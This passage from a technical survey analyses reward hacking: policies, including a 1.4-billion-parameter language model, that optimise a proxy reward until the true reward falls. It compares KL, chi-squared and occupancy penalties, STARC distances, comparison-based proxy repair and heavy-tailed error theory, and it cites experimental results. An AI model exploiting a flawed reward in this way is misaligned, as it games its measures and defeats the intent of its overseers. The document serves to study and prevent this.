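Developers of language models usually keep a model near its base policy by penalising the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of answers. This penalty is weak against heavy-tailed errors. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it also has a problem in tasks with many steps, because it compares only actions. If a policy is allowed to double the probability of each action, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 times as likely.

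In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

For any positive correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, and almost any penalty on the divergence between action distributions, there is provably a task where some policy improves the penalised proxy and lowers the true reward. The proof uses a good state that the base policy leaves with a small probability at each step, and a bad state that no policy can leave. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if the base policy leaves the good state 1% of the time and the harmful policy leaves it 2% of the time, this small change in behaviour raises the weight on the bad state by a third.

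A penalty on the divergence between occupancy measures detects this kind of drift. The two penalties are identical for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Experiments with the true reward in view

To apply the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The χ² divergence can't be calculated exactly in a large environment, so they train a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and estimate the density ratio from its output.

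They tested the method in five environments:

- Traffic control, where the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- Pandemic policy, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. The base policy imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies.
- Insulin dosing, where the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy is the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers.
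- A small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. The base policy is a good one that takes a random action 10% of the time.
- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained on a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

In all five, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy. Training on the proxy without a penalty led the policy to states and actions where they were no longer correlated, and its true reward fell below the base policy's every time.

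The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
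| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Staying near the base policy helped. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the best occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 21%, perhaps because a policy near past government strategies can't be very good. Chi-squared penalties did best in four environments, but a KL penalty on occupancy did best in the pandemic simulation.

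These results are weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In the traffic simulation, a chi-squared occupancy penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. In the insulin simulation, a quarter of the best strength gave −93.3 and five times the best strength gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy.

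In all four simulations, the best chi-squared penalty had a λ equal to one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The formula gives this value for a correlation of 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the most successful policies came from penalties weaker than the theorem requires.

A designer who knows only that r is positive could set λ to the proxy's full standard deviation, the most the formula ever requires. When applied to the occupancy of states and actions, this penalty clearly beat the base policy in the traffic and tomato environments and barely beat it in the pandemic simulation. In the insulin simulation, it produced the −113.3 result. The theorem rules out such a result for a policy that exactly maximises the penalised proxy, because the base policy would have scored higher on that measure. So either the training or the estimate of the divergence must have failed, and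 a designer without the true reward might not have noticed.

The language-model test is also limited because the larger reward model, though a better measure than the small one, isn't the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation. They also had GPT-4o mini, another language model, compare the trained models' answers with the base model's. In the median run, answers from chi-squared training won 52.8% of the comparisons, and those from KL training won 51.5%. One of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while the chi-squared runs all stayed between 52% and 54%.

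The test supports the view that the chi-squared penalty is easier to tune than the KL penalty. Models trained with chi-squared beat the base model at every strength tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

### Choosing r without the true reward

Liu and colleagues search for r without using the true reward. The table gives the worst cases at the values of r they selected, on a scale where the base policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the true reward. "Worst case" means the worst reward with the assumed correlation, leaving out behaviour that the base policy never shows.

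| Environment | Assumed r | Worst case for Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst case for Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The newer method did better in every row, by a very large margin in the first two. Some of the improvement comes from estimating the density ratio more carefully. When Liu and colleagues trained the older method's network for longer, the older method's worst case in the tomato environment improved to −1.1, which was better than their own method's.

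But every number in the table is negative. The base policy's worst case is 0 by definition, so a designer who wanted the best worst case would not have trained at all. At the assumed correlations, neither method produced a policy that the bound certifies as safe.

Liu and colleagues' method still beat the base policy in all five environments on the true reward, which the experimenters could see. In traffic, for example, it raised the true reward from −1,004 to −750, although the older method did better, reaching −666. The method seems useful in practice, but its guarantee didn't hold and so can't explain its success.

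The worst-case gain was positive only for the version of the method that limits the possible true rewards to weighted sums of known features. That version guaranteed a gain of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. For the same policies, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when evaluated on features from the true reward, which include commute time and political cost, so assuming the wrong list of features removed the guarantee.

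Their results also depended on the choice of r. In traffic, only the policies trained at r = 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy on the true reward. In the insulin simulation, only those trained at 0.7 or more did. A lower r should make the method more cautious and so keep the policy near the base policy. Yet at r = 0.1 the insulin policy scored −169,300, against −79,700 for the base policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but that doesn't explain why the policy scored so far below the base policy. Errors in the estimated density ratio are a more likely cause.

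They suggest starting with a moderate r if nothing better is available, since training with r at 0.3 or 0.4 gave the most robust policies in the traffic and tomato environments. That advice would have failed in the insulin simulation. They also sketch a method that minimises the largest regret over all possible values of r, but haven't tested it.

### What the designer has to know about the true reward

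However, r and the average error both depend on the true reward. The four possible true rewards considered earlier for the idle-or-working machine all produced the same training record, but their correlations with the proxy under the coin-tossing policy are 1, 0.43, 0.09 and −1. The designer can't tell which is right from the proxy or the base policy's behaviour, so restricting the bound to ordinary behaviour still requires evidence about the true reward.

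It does make the evidence easier to get, because the designer can sample the base policy's behaviour before any training, and people already know how to judge such samples. Liu and colleagues point out that with true-reward labels for some of these samples, the designer can calculate a confidence interval for the correlation r using Fisher's z-transformation, a standard statistical method. If 100 independent samples show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. For the policy with x = 1 and χ² = 1.5, using the lower end reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to about 0.2.

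The labels still have to track the true reward, as in any test against human ratings. Samples can also miss errors that are rare but large enough to affect the average. An error of 100 that occurs once in 1,000 answers adds 0.1 to the average error, but a random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no example of it.

The other serious objection is about behaviour that the base policy never shows, where the worst case is unlimited. Trained policies don't always avoid such behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' traffic experiments, the policy from the older method spent about 0.04% of its time on states and actions that they never saw under the base policy. Training the density-ratio network for longer halved this, and their own method brought it to zero. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network detected no such behaviour for any method, but they suspect that it may have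 missed it.

The harm a policy can do by occasionally leaving familiar states and actions depends on how low the true reward can go there. In the tomato environment, the older method's policy spent 0.025% of its time on unfamiliar states and actions. This lowers the worst case by only 0.025 standard deviations if the worst possible reward there is −100 standard deviations, but by 2.5 if it is −10,000, which is more than the contribution of everything the policy does in familiar states. The designer would need a lower bound on the true reward to know which figure applies, and can't get one from the base policy's behaviour.

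A designer could widen the base policy to try more things, as Laidlaw and colleagues did by adding random actions in the tomato environment. Less behaviour is then out of bounds, and the density ratios for unusual actions are smaller. But r then has to hold over the unusual actions too, and people would have to judge behaviour they rarely see. The base policy for an insulin pump or a car would also have to carry out those actions.

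## The case for measuring the error with limited access to the true reward

The angle-based rule requires θ and the correlation-based rule requires r, both of which depend on the true reward. Most designers have some access to it. A doctor can score some of an insulin controller's decisions, a traffic planner can look up commute times, and people who can't write down what they want can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer. If this information is good enough, a designer can measure how wrong the proxy is instead of assuming a value for the error.

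### A distance that tracks harm

To measure the error, the designer needs a distance between rewards that is small only when it is safe to optimise one in place of the other. Skalse and colleagues define a family of such distances in *STARC*, short for standardised reward comparison. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard version, without the parts that cannot affect how policies are ranked.
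2. Normalise: divide each standard version by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Take the distance between the two results.

The projection M from the angle-based rule is one way to canonicalise. Another is easier to estimate in large environments. The designer picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces the reward for action a in state s with the average over next states s′ of

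R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the return the fixed policy collects from state s onwards. The result is how much better the action is than what the fixed policy does on average. For the idle-or-working machine, with the coin-tosser as the fixed policy, the steps give:

| | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, ¼, 0) |
| Canonicalised | (−0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −0.75) | (−0.41, 0.41, 0.03, −0.03) |
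| Normalised | (−0.50, 0.50, 0.50, −0.50) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0.05, −0.05) |

The distance between the normalised vectors is 0.69, which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. The scale runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 2, when they are exact opposites. The projection M gives 44 degrees because it removes the irrelevant parts slightly differently.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete. A metric is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. More exactly, there is a constant U such that, whenever policy B has at least as high a proxy return as policy A,

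J₀(A) − J₀(B) ≤ U · (max J₀ − min J₀) · distance

where J₀ is the true return. Completeness is the converse. For some positive constant L, there is always a switch from one policy to another that doesn't lower the proxy return but loses at least L times the range of true returns times the distance. A large distance is therefore never a false alarm, although training may not find the harmful switch.

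For the machine, the worst such switch is from working steadily to a policy that starts 91% of the time when idle and always stops when working. Both policies have a proxy return of 1.25, but the true return falls from 1 to −0.125, a drop of three eighths of the range.

The geometry behind the stopping rule shows that the projected angle gives a sound bound. If θ is at most 90 degrees, a switch that doesn't lower the proxy return lowers the true return by at most sin θ times the true reward's projected length per unit of distance. No switch is longer than the polytope's diameter, so multiplying this rate by the diameter bounds the total loss. For the machine, the bound is 0.69 × 1.34 × 2.49 = 2.3, about twice the actual worst loss.

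Any two metrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect anyone to improve much on STARC. But the factors depend on the environment, so a designer who has measured a distance still has to work them out to know how much true return is at risk.

The metrics also did well in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and calculated the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, a distance Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, and 0.86 for the STARC metric most similar to it.

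### What the measurement requires

To compute a STARC distance, the designer needs values of both the proxy and the true reward. In a large environment they can estimate the distance by sampling, but they still need a numerical true reward for each sampled transition and each step of the runs used to estimate V. If they sample transitions uniformly, most will come from situations that ordinary behaviour seldom reaches, and people find these hard to score.

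Sampling can also be inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, where they knew the true reward.

| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward plus potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | not given | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
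| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, even though the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the method turns all noise into extra distance, but that doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two rewards would explain both errors, because it pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between perpendicular vectors. For a reasonably good proxy, this error is safe, because a designer who entered 53 degrees into the stopping rule would only stop too early.

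### Getting θ from data or from experts

Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain θ, from how the proxy was learned or from expert judgement, but they try neither in their experiments. They refer to *STARC* for expert judgement.

To get θ from the amount of data, the designer needs a theorem that limits the error, and such theorems assume a model of the person who supplied the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a limit on the largest error in the inferred reward, based on how often the person visited each state. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on exactly how much better those actions are. To behave like this, a real person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. If we assume only that the person eventually learns to act well, there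 is no such limit in general, because someone who only avoids bad actions doesn't reveal how bad those actions are.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the true reward is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among as few as p + 1 well-chosen runs can, in the best case, determine it up to scale. But designers generally don't know whether the reward has this form or which runs to choose, so they need many more comparisons in practice.

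The amount of data can also guide optimisation without an angle. Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting KL divergence to near the point where their upper bound on the gain in true reward stops rising. For their largest dataset, which had 300,000 comparisons, that point is a KL divergence of about 6.4 if one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given question. This is roughly the KL divergence of best-of-1,600 sampling.

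This ceiling limits how much a designer can gain, but doesn't guarantee that they will gain anything. To guarantee a gain, Aouad and colleagues choose the comparisons themselves. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once, and score each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward model trained on whatever comparisons happen to be available. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, in which a learned reward converges to the true one as data accumulate, but a policy trained on it can still fail unless the designer lowers the reward estimates where the data are sparse.

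### What a few exact readings certify

Suppose an expert can measure the true return of a policy exactly. The designer picks two policies and takes the difference between their true returns as one measurement. This measurement equals the dot product of the projected true reward with the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The projected true reward lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is 196 × 4 = 784 for a 14 by 14 grid with five actions. Fewer independent readings than this leave some direction unmeasured, and the true reward could have a component of any size in that direction. If that component is large enough compared with what the expert measured, the angle to the proxy can be as close to 90 degrees as we like, or larger if no reading was along the proxy. So without further assumptions, the readings can't guarantee an upper bound on the angle below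 90 degrees.

A cap on the size of the true reward changes this. Let B be the largest possible length of the projected true reward, and let s be the true gain per unit of distance along the projected proxy. The designer can measure s with one reading, by comparing the base policy with a policy slightly further along that direction. The reading equals the length of the projected true reward times cos θ, so

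cos θ ≥ s / B

If s is 0.8 and B is 1, θ is at most 37 degrees. For the same s, the bound loosens to 66 degrees if B is 2 and to 78 degrees if B is 4.

Measuring the true reward in other directions doesn't improve this bound while any direction remains unmeasured. A large component in that direction could still bring the true reward's length up to B, so the designer has to keep using B as the length.

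The designer's only obvious source for B is a limit on the reward for a single step. If every entry of the idle-or-working machine's true reward is between −1 and 1, the reward vector's length is at most 2, so B can be set to 2. The measured gain along the proxy is 0.97 per unit, which guarantees that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 61 degrees. The actual angle is 44 degrees.

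The same method is much weaker in a large environment. With 10,000 entries between −1 and 1, the length could be as much as 100. If only 100 of these entries are non-zero, the actual length and the reading are both at most 10. The method then cannot be used to certify an angle below 84 degrees, even if the proxy is perfect.

Nobody seems to have measured such a cap. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true reward of every outcome is between −1 and 1, which is a reasonable convention for a proof but not evidence about what people want. A designer who asks people only for comparisons can't get a cap from the answers alone because, as *UBP2* (2026) points out, comparisons show which of two runs is better but not the scale of the reward.

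With enough comparisons, the designer doesn't need a cap. A comparison between two policies shows which side of a flat boundary the true reward is on, and several boundaries can confine it to a narrow cone around the proxy. The machine has two dimensions, so two comparisons can be enough. If the true return rises for a move 45 degrees to one side of the projected proxy and for a move 45 degrees to the other side, θ is at most 45 degrees. But the designer needs at least as many comparisons as dimensions, for the same reason as before. That is feasible for the grid, if somebody can make 784 error-free comparisons, but not for a language model.

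### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

The designer can use people's answers to correct a faulty proxy instead of measuring its error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected proxy, pair its runs with the reference policy's, and ask people which run in each pair is better. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the current proxy encourages, where its errors do the most damage.

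They then update the correction to fit all the answers so far. The training objective discourages changes to the reward of runs that the original proxy ranked correctly. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the objective favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because the usual problem is a proxy that rewards something too highly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret against the best policy for a version of the method that explores more widely. Each round compares two policies, and their average regret, summed over T rounds, grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on regret per round about tenfold. The guarantee doesn't require any limit on how wrong the original proxy was.

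It requires several other things. The designer must know the environment's transition probabilities, although a second theorem, with a looser limit, covers unknown ones. The true return must be a weighted sum of known features of a run. People must answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a run depends only on how much higher its return is:

P(prefer run 1 to run 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return 1 − return 2)))

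The designer must also know an upper bound W on the length of the weight vector, which again limits the size of the true reward.

The guarantee is very sensitive to W because it contains a factor κ, which measures how little a comparison reveals when one run is so much better than the other that the answer is almost certain. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' small test of the theorem, W is 1.5 and κ is about 405. If W were 3, κ would be about 163,000.

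That test ran for 50,000 rounds in three random environments with 6 states and 3 actions, where all the assumptions held. Over the second half, regret grew more slowly than √T, as the theorem predicts. The algorithm keeps a list of policies that could still be the best given the answers so far, and uses an error margin to determine which ones to drop. If the margin is too wide, the algorithm never drops any. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the width by hand to the smallest value that kept the best policy on the list at least 99% of the time, a check that requires already knowing the best policy.

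The main experiments used simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering. They left out the wider exploration, so the √T limit doesn't apply to them. In every simulation except traffic, the repaired proxy produced clearly better policies than any competing method after just two updates. In traffic it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. By the end it had matched or beaten every competitor in every simulation. The competitors' results often fluctuated as comparisons accumulated, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say makes those methods impractical for a designer who can't check the true return.

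Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. But with a random reward in place of the proxy, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance in the tomato environment. This suggests that a rough proxy is useful as a starting point.

All the answers in these experiments came from the simulator's true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise added. In the tomato environment, slightly increasing the noise had no effect, but doubling its scale made the results worse. At that level, a comparison that had been answered correctly 90% of the time was answered correctly only 75% of the time. The experiments are good evidence that the method uses comparisons efficiently, but they don't test whether people's comparisons reflect what the designers want.

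### Human judgement as another proxy

An expert's score is also a stand-in for the true reward. Suppose the expert scores according to a reward that is φ degrees from the true one, and the designer measures an angle of 30 degrees between the proxy and the expert's scores. The angle between the proxy and the true reward could then be as large as 30° + φ, and the designer has not measured φ.

The measurement can still be useful. A doctor's opinion of an insulin dose is probably much closer to the patient's interests than the cost of insulin is, and a later blood test is closer still. But the designer has to argue on other grounds that φ is small.

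A designer who uses comparisons also has to assume how people turn their preferences into answers. According to *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most methods that learn from preferences model this step wrongly. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare the returns of two runs, but they may instead judge how good the decisions were. A driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a higher return than one who waits, but most people would say the first drove worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements of short segments fit the quality of decisions better than the return. They ask about whole runs to reduce this problem.

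The mathematics of wrong models is best developed for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, even if the model is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for the standard models this ambiguity is harmless as long as the designer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the person acted. It can matter in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A person who values A at 1 and B at 0 behaves like one who values A at 0 and B at 1, since the action is worth ½ to both. If the action leads to A nine times in ten in the new environment, it is worth 0.9 to the first person and 0.1 to the second.

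A slightly wrong model of how behaviour depends on reward can cause larger errors in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that, in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, people with almost opposite rewards can behave almost identically. An arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can therefore nearly reverse the inferred ranking.

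This happens when people barely care which option they get. A Boltzmann-rational person who values one option 0.001 more than another chooses it 50.025% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. An observer would need about 16 million choices to tell the two people apart. The designer can avoid the problem by excluding rewards whose projected length is very small or very large. For Boltzmann-rational people, a small enough error in the observed behaviour then causes only a small error in the ranking.

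The same work proves that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, makes the worst-case STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes such rewards as nearly orthogonal, but a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The result is worrying because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. An error in the assumed transition probabilities can have the same effect. An error in the assumed noisiness of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

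The discounting result also depends on very large rewards. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and their true reward includes potential shaping that assigns 1,000 to one state. The shaping cancels over a whole run, so the person ignores it. If the designer evaluates the same reward with a discount factor of 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 every time the system enters that state. This penalty could outweigh everything the person's behaviour revealed. If the size of the reward were capped, the penalty would be small whenever the error in the discount factor was small. A designer who could justify such a cap would therefore have less to fear from a slightly wrong model, and would also have a way to certify an angle.

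### Testing the true return instead

A designer who can measure the true return of each new policy may not need the angle θ, a cap or a model of how the proxy is wrong. They can save the policy at regular intervals during training, measure the true return of each checkpoint, and keep the best one. For the idle-or-working machine, they would go back to the edge of the triangle once they saw the true return start to fall.

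If the measurements are exact, keeping the best checkpoint also avoids the main drawback of the angle-based rule, which is that it gives up true reward by stopping early. The best checkpoint can't be worse than the fully optimised policy, because that policy is one of the checkpoints.

Skalse and colleagues object that evaluating trained policies requires a lot of resources, and that a poor result may come from poor training rather than a poor reward. The second problem matters for comparing reward-learning methods, but not for deciding when to stop. The first is a real difficulty. If the true return of a single run has a standard deviation of 1, an expert has to score about 800 runs of each of two policies to detect a difference of 0.1 at two standard errors.

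Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favours lucky policies. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the expert scores 100 runs of each, the highest average will overstate the true return by about 0.19. Scoring new runs of the chosen policy corrects the overestimate.

Testing is least suitable where a bad policy does harm during the test. A designer can't give an insulin controller to patients to find out whether it has become dangerous. They could test it in a simulator, but the simulator's score would be another proxy. An angle bound, by contrast, applies before anyone runs the new policy.

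An angle bound can also reduce the number of tests, because steps that pass the angle-based rule don't need one. The designer can then save the expert's time for the steps that fail. Karwowski and colleagues' procedure for refining the proxy during training is similar, but it needs a source that supplies a valid new θ with every new proxy. In a large environment, an expert who only measures returns can't provide a θ below 90 degrees unless the size of the true reward is capped.

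## Whether rare, extreme errors can be ruled out

A sample of the base policy's answers can miss rare but enormous errors. How much this matters depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### How a huge error can fit inside a small KL divergence

The usual KL penalty can fail completely against heavy-tailed errors, as Kwa and colleagues prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as

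U = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Formally, the error is heavy-tailed if e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every a above zero. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, we can find another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as we like.

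To prove it, choose a large threshold t and raise the total probability of all outcomes above t to c/t, scaling down everything else to make room. The outcomes above t average more than t, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

which is less than (c/t) · log( 1 / P(X > t) ). With a heavy tail, P(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for any a, however small, so the logarithm is less than at and the whole cost is less than ca. The cost therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow as fast as t and the cost would level off near c.

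Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−3. The table shows three ways of moving a little probability into the tail.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | After | Rise in mean error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.02 | 10^6 |
| 1 million | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10^8 |
| 1 billion | 10^−27 | 0.000001 | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10^15 |

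A small KL divergence cannot raise the mean of a light-tailed error by much. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, a KL divergence of d can raise its mean by at most √(2d), which is 0.2 for the 0.02 in the first row. A small chi-squared divergence rules out a large increase even for the heavy-tailed error, because the first move has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. A model can produce any reweighting of whole answers by adjusting its next-token probabilities, and the KL divergences of the individual token choices add up to the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of answers. Penalising the divergence at each token therefore gives no more protection than penalising it over whole answers.

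If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can't change it much in either direction. With a standard normal true reward and a KL divergence of 0.02, the true reward again changes by at most 0.2, while the proxy reward rises by about 15. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but the name overstates the result. Optimisation achieves almost nothing in this case, but it doesn't leave the designer much worse off than the base policy would.

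### Independent errors

KL-penalised training works if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β) because U = V + X. If V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of the error but not that of the true reward. The true reward therefore ends up exactly as high as if the designer had optimised it directly with the same penalty, and the only drawback is some extra KL divergence. If the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

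The same division between heavy and light tails appears when the designer simply picks high-scoring answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to best-of-n sampling as n grows, for a true reward with a limited range and an independent error:

- With normal errors, the average true reward climbs to the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the base policy's average and the best value.
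- With power-law errors, it eventually returns to the base policy's average.

Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true reward then levels off at 0.90 with Laplace errors of scale 0.1, but at 0.58 with errors of scale 1, which is hardly better than the base average of 0.5.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. In their model, power-law errors produce the strong form. As optimisation increases, the average true reward of the selected options rises, then falls back to where it started, and the proxy and the true reward become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. The correlation is negative because an option with a low true reward needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and when a power-law error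 exceeds a high level, the excess tends to be proportional to that level. Among the options above the cut-off, those with the lowest true reward therefore tend to have the highest proxy scores.

They derive a rough rule that, with such errors, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/r² − 1) can backfire, where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. If r is 0.9, the designer should select at least about the top half. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extremely good option, so the proxy becomes more reliable as the designer selects a smaller fraction.

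Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with true rewards twice as variable as most of the errors. When the errors were normally distributed, the true reward kept rising. When they were log-normal or followed a power law, it rose at first, then began to fall at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases. They report that it peaked near 100,000 in the sixth. That is just beyond the range they simulated, so the figure is probably a rough reading of a noisy curve.

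### Errors that depend on the true reward

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. In a footnote, they give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal and the proxy equals V except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V.

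Suppose the designer accepts only answers that score above a high cut-off. An excellent answer could pass, but such answers are far rarer than mediocre ones with large errors that raise their scores, so nearly everything that passes has a true reward between −1 and 1. The footnote gives the limiting average as 0, but it should be 1, because an answer with a true reward of 1 needs a smaller error to pass than one with a true reward of 0, and this advantage grows with the cut-off. The average is about 0.57 at a cut-off of 10 and approaches 1 as the cut-off rises. The example still makes its point after this correction, since a cut-off of 10 on a perfect proxy would guarantee a true reward of at least 10, while here even the strictest selection yields an average of no more than about 1.

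Dependence can also make selection harmful. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score cut-off | Share of answers above it | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23% | 66% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
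| 4 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.023% | 7% |

The wider spread of the incorrect answers eventually outweighs their lower average. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal but their variance depends on the true reward, strong selection favours whatever level of true reward has the noisiest scores. In their simulations with noisier scores for worse answers, true reward clearly declined in four of six cases, and in the case with the largest decline, best-of-n did worse than random choice. In one of the four cases, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

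Evidence suggests that real reward models have this flaw. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so incorrect responses could make up most of the highest-scoring ones. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that dependence, not heavy tails, explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under optimisation.

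If the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true reward, the harm may be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every value of the true reward, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores drives the average true reward to minus infinity. This happens because the tail of the error is slightly heavier for worse options, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options. Even perfect measurements of the error's mean and variance at every value of the true reward would not reveal the problem.

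Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two dependent cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b that of the error, and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high cut-off m, the average true reward is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

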